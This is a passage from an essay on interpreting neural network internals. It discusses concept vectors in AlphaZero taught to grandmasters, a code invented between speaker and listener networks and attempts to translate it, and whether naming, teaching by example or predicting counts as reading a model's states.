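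The descriptions based on shape are small programs rather than words. Each takes 44 numbers, for things like how sharply the chain bends and twists, and predicts where the feature will be active. When Setlur and colleagues ablated features with such descriptions, the model's predictions about which parts of the protein touch each other changed in the direction expected from the descriptions, which supported them. The descriptions still relied on outside facts, since the shapes came from AlphaFold, another network, which had learned from structures that people had measured in laboratories.

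### Chess ideas taught to grandmasters

Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that researchers could still read many human chess concepts from its activations. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) tested another chess network with probes for ideas such as control of the centre. The probes were up to 85% accurate in early layers but only 50% to 65% accurate in deeper ones, which they take to mean that the network drifts towards concepts unlike ours. That may be right, but the probes could also have missed concepts stored in another form. Linear probes for black and white discs did badly on a network for that reason.

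Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, set out to find concepts that human players lack and teach them to people. Their method goes roughly as follows:

1. When AlphaZero chooses a move, it compares many possible continuations. Take the one it prefers and a worse one, and look for a vector v, with most of its entries zero, such that v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻ at each step, where z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations along the better and worse lines.
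2. Discard the vector if it could just as well have come from human games. To judge this, they compared the activations that AlphaZero's own games produce with those that grandmasters' games produce.
3. Find positions that fit the vector well, and train another chess program on them. Keep the vector only if that program then gets better at new positions of the same type.
4. Show the surviving positions to people.

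Four leading grandmasters, including former and current world champions, tried some puzzles, saw AlphaZero's moves in positions that illustrated the same concepts, and then tried new puzzles. They chose AlphaZero's moves more often in the new puzzles than in the first ones. In one example position, most strong players would use a rook to continue the attack on an exposed king, but AlphaZero moves its queen away to regroup on the other side of the board. Schut and colleagues describe the idea as something like manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, but they think any short label oversimplifies it.

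If the grandmasters did learn these concepts, then a concept can be taught without a word for it. But the evidence is weak because only four players took part, and each saw only 36 to 48 puzzles across the lesson and the tests before and after it, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). A few lucky guesses could have changed a score noticeably. The players may also have improved through practice, or by picking up a general sense of the moves AlphaZero tends to play. A useful control would be to give other players the same lesson with positions picked at random from AlphaZero's games. And because the method discarded any vector that another program couldn't learn from examples, the study can't show how much of what AlphaZero represents is teachable.

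Interventions played only a small part in this work. The 2023 version reports tests in which researchers amplified a concept vector inside AlphaZero, but they did this for themes that people had already labelled, so it is less clear whether AlphaZero itself uses the new vectors.

A grandmaster could also learn the wrong thing from the examples, as Quine's linguist might with "gavagai". For example, the player might learn to bring the queen back whenever an attack has stalled, a rule that happens to solve every puzzle. The researchers can detect such a mistake much more easily than the linguist can, because they can use the vector to score any position, including ones nobody has ever played. They can then look for positions where the player's rule and the vector disagree, even without knowing what the concept is. They do need a player who understands chess, since the rules and aim of the game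 are what the grandmaster and AlphaZero have in common.

### A code that two networks invented

In *Neural Babel*, a 2025 UniReps project, a "speaker" network received five objects that differed in colour, shape and outline thickness. A rule such as "blue" or "triangle or thick outline" selected some of them. The speaker produced a message of 12 numbers, and a "listener" network used this message to classify objects, one at a time, as selected or not. The researchers trained the two networks together without specifying a code, so the code developed during training. On new examples, the listener was right 99.56% of the time.

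The researchers then trained a third network to translate messages into rules. It got 38.17% of whole rules and 63.76% of individual words exactly right. Different rules can select the same objects, and counting those matches as correct raised the whole-rule score to 43.24%. The translator chose each of the three words in a rule separately, and only 61% of its answers made sense as rules. Of those, 70.81% selected the right objects.

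The translator had learned from nearly 1.4 million messages, each paired with the rule behind it, so it had a parallel text. Its score is therefore weak evidence of how well anyone could translate without one. The score may be low partly because the messages don't really contain rules. After UniReps subtracted the average message, two messages about the same rule had an average similarity of only 0.246, where 1 would mean they pointed in the same direction. The speaker only has to get the right objects accepted. If the one red object in a scene is also the only triangle, it doesn't matter whether the message means "red" or "triangle".

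A researcher could test what a message means by giving it to the listener with each possible object and noting which ones the listener accepts. Three colours, three shapes and three outlines make only 27 objects. If the listener accepts the nine red ones and nothing else, she has learned everything about what the message does to the listener, and "red" is a good translation. If it accepts an odd assortment, the message was probably about that particular scene, and no rule will translate it well. She doesn't need paired examples for this, but she does need to see the objects, or she will know only that the accepted ones have the same first digit.

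In earlier work that UniReps builds on, Jacob Andreas and Dan Klein found that one linear transformation could turn messages in a similar code into their negations. Negation is easier than most meanings to recognise from effects alone, because the listener accepts what it previously rejected. But this reversal wouldn't show which of the two messages meant "red" and which meant "not red".

In *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025) tried to translate codes invented by networks without paired examples, using methods others had developed for human languages. They found that codes were easier to translate when the networks had to communicate about more varied things. As with vec2vec, someone still has to know the subject matter well enough to choose suitable human text to match the code against.

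### New words, examples and predictions

A researcher who finds a state that matches no existing word can give it a new name, teach others to recognise it from examples, or learn to predict what it does. These are different achievements, and people who say they can read a state might mean any of them.

A new name is of little use by itself. Nanda's neuron was already called L5N1393, and "wrr" and "chutter" are only names for two of the vervets' sounds. A name becomes useful once people learn, from a definition or examples, to apply it correctly to new cases. Schut and colleagues avoided new words by relying on chess champions' ability to pick up patterns, though they expect that other fields may need new words.

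Prediction is more substantial. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* concludes that researchers should worry less about interpreting internal states and more about reliably predicting and controlling a model's output. For many purposes that would be enough. But someone can predict effects without understanding them, like the researcher who lost her token table and could still predict that the answer would change from token 23 to token 21. I would call it reading only when she can describe the effects in terms that mean something to her, as when an Othello player predicts which moves will become legal.

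Teaching by example is closer to what we normally mean by reading, even if no words are involved. People learn "red" mostly from examples, and we still say they understand it if they can't define it. If a grandmaster can reliably pick out new positions that call for AlphaZero's unnamed idea, and would pick differently from someone who had learned a similar but mistaken rule, it seems fair to say the grandmaster has learned to read that vector. The four players in the study showed signs of the first ability, but nobody has tested the second.

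A grandmaster who has learned a new chess concept from examples would also make further experiments possible. To test whether a state carries information about a concept and whether the model uses it, researchers need to be able to recognise instances of the concept independently. They can do this for "mine" in Othello, because they can tell whose disc is whose without looking at the activations. They can't do it for a new chess concept until someone can recognise instances without consulting the vector. The grandmaster could do this, though only as well as they had learned the concept from the examples.

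Examples help explain a feature only to people who understand the examples. A biologist who looks at a hundred proteins on which a feature is active may notice that they all bind the same metal, because she can find out what each protein does. If she had only a hundred strings of letters, she could perhaps learn to guess which string came next on the list, but, like someone sorting Indus seals, she would not know what the strings meant.
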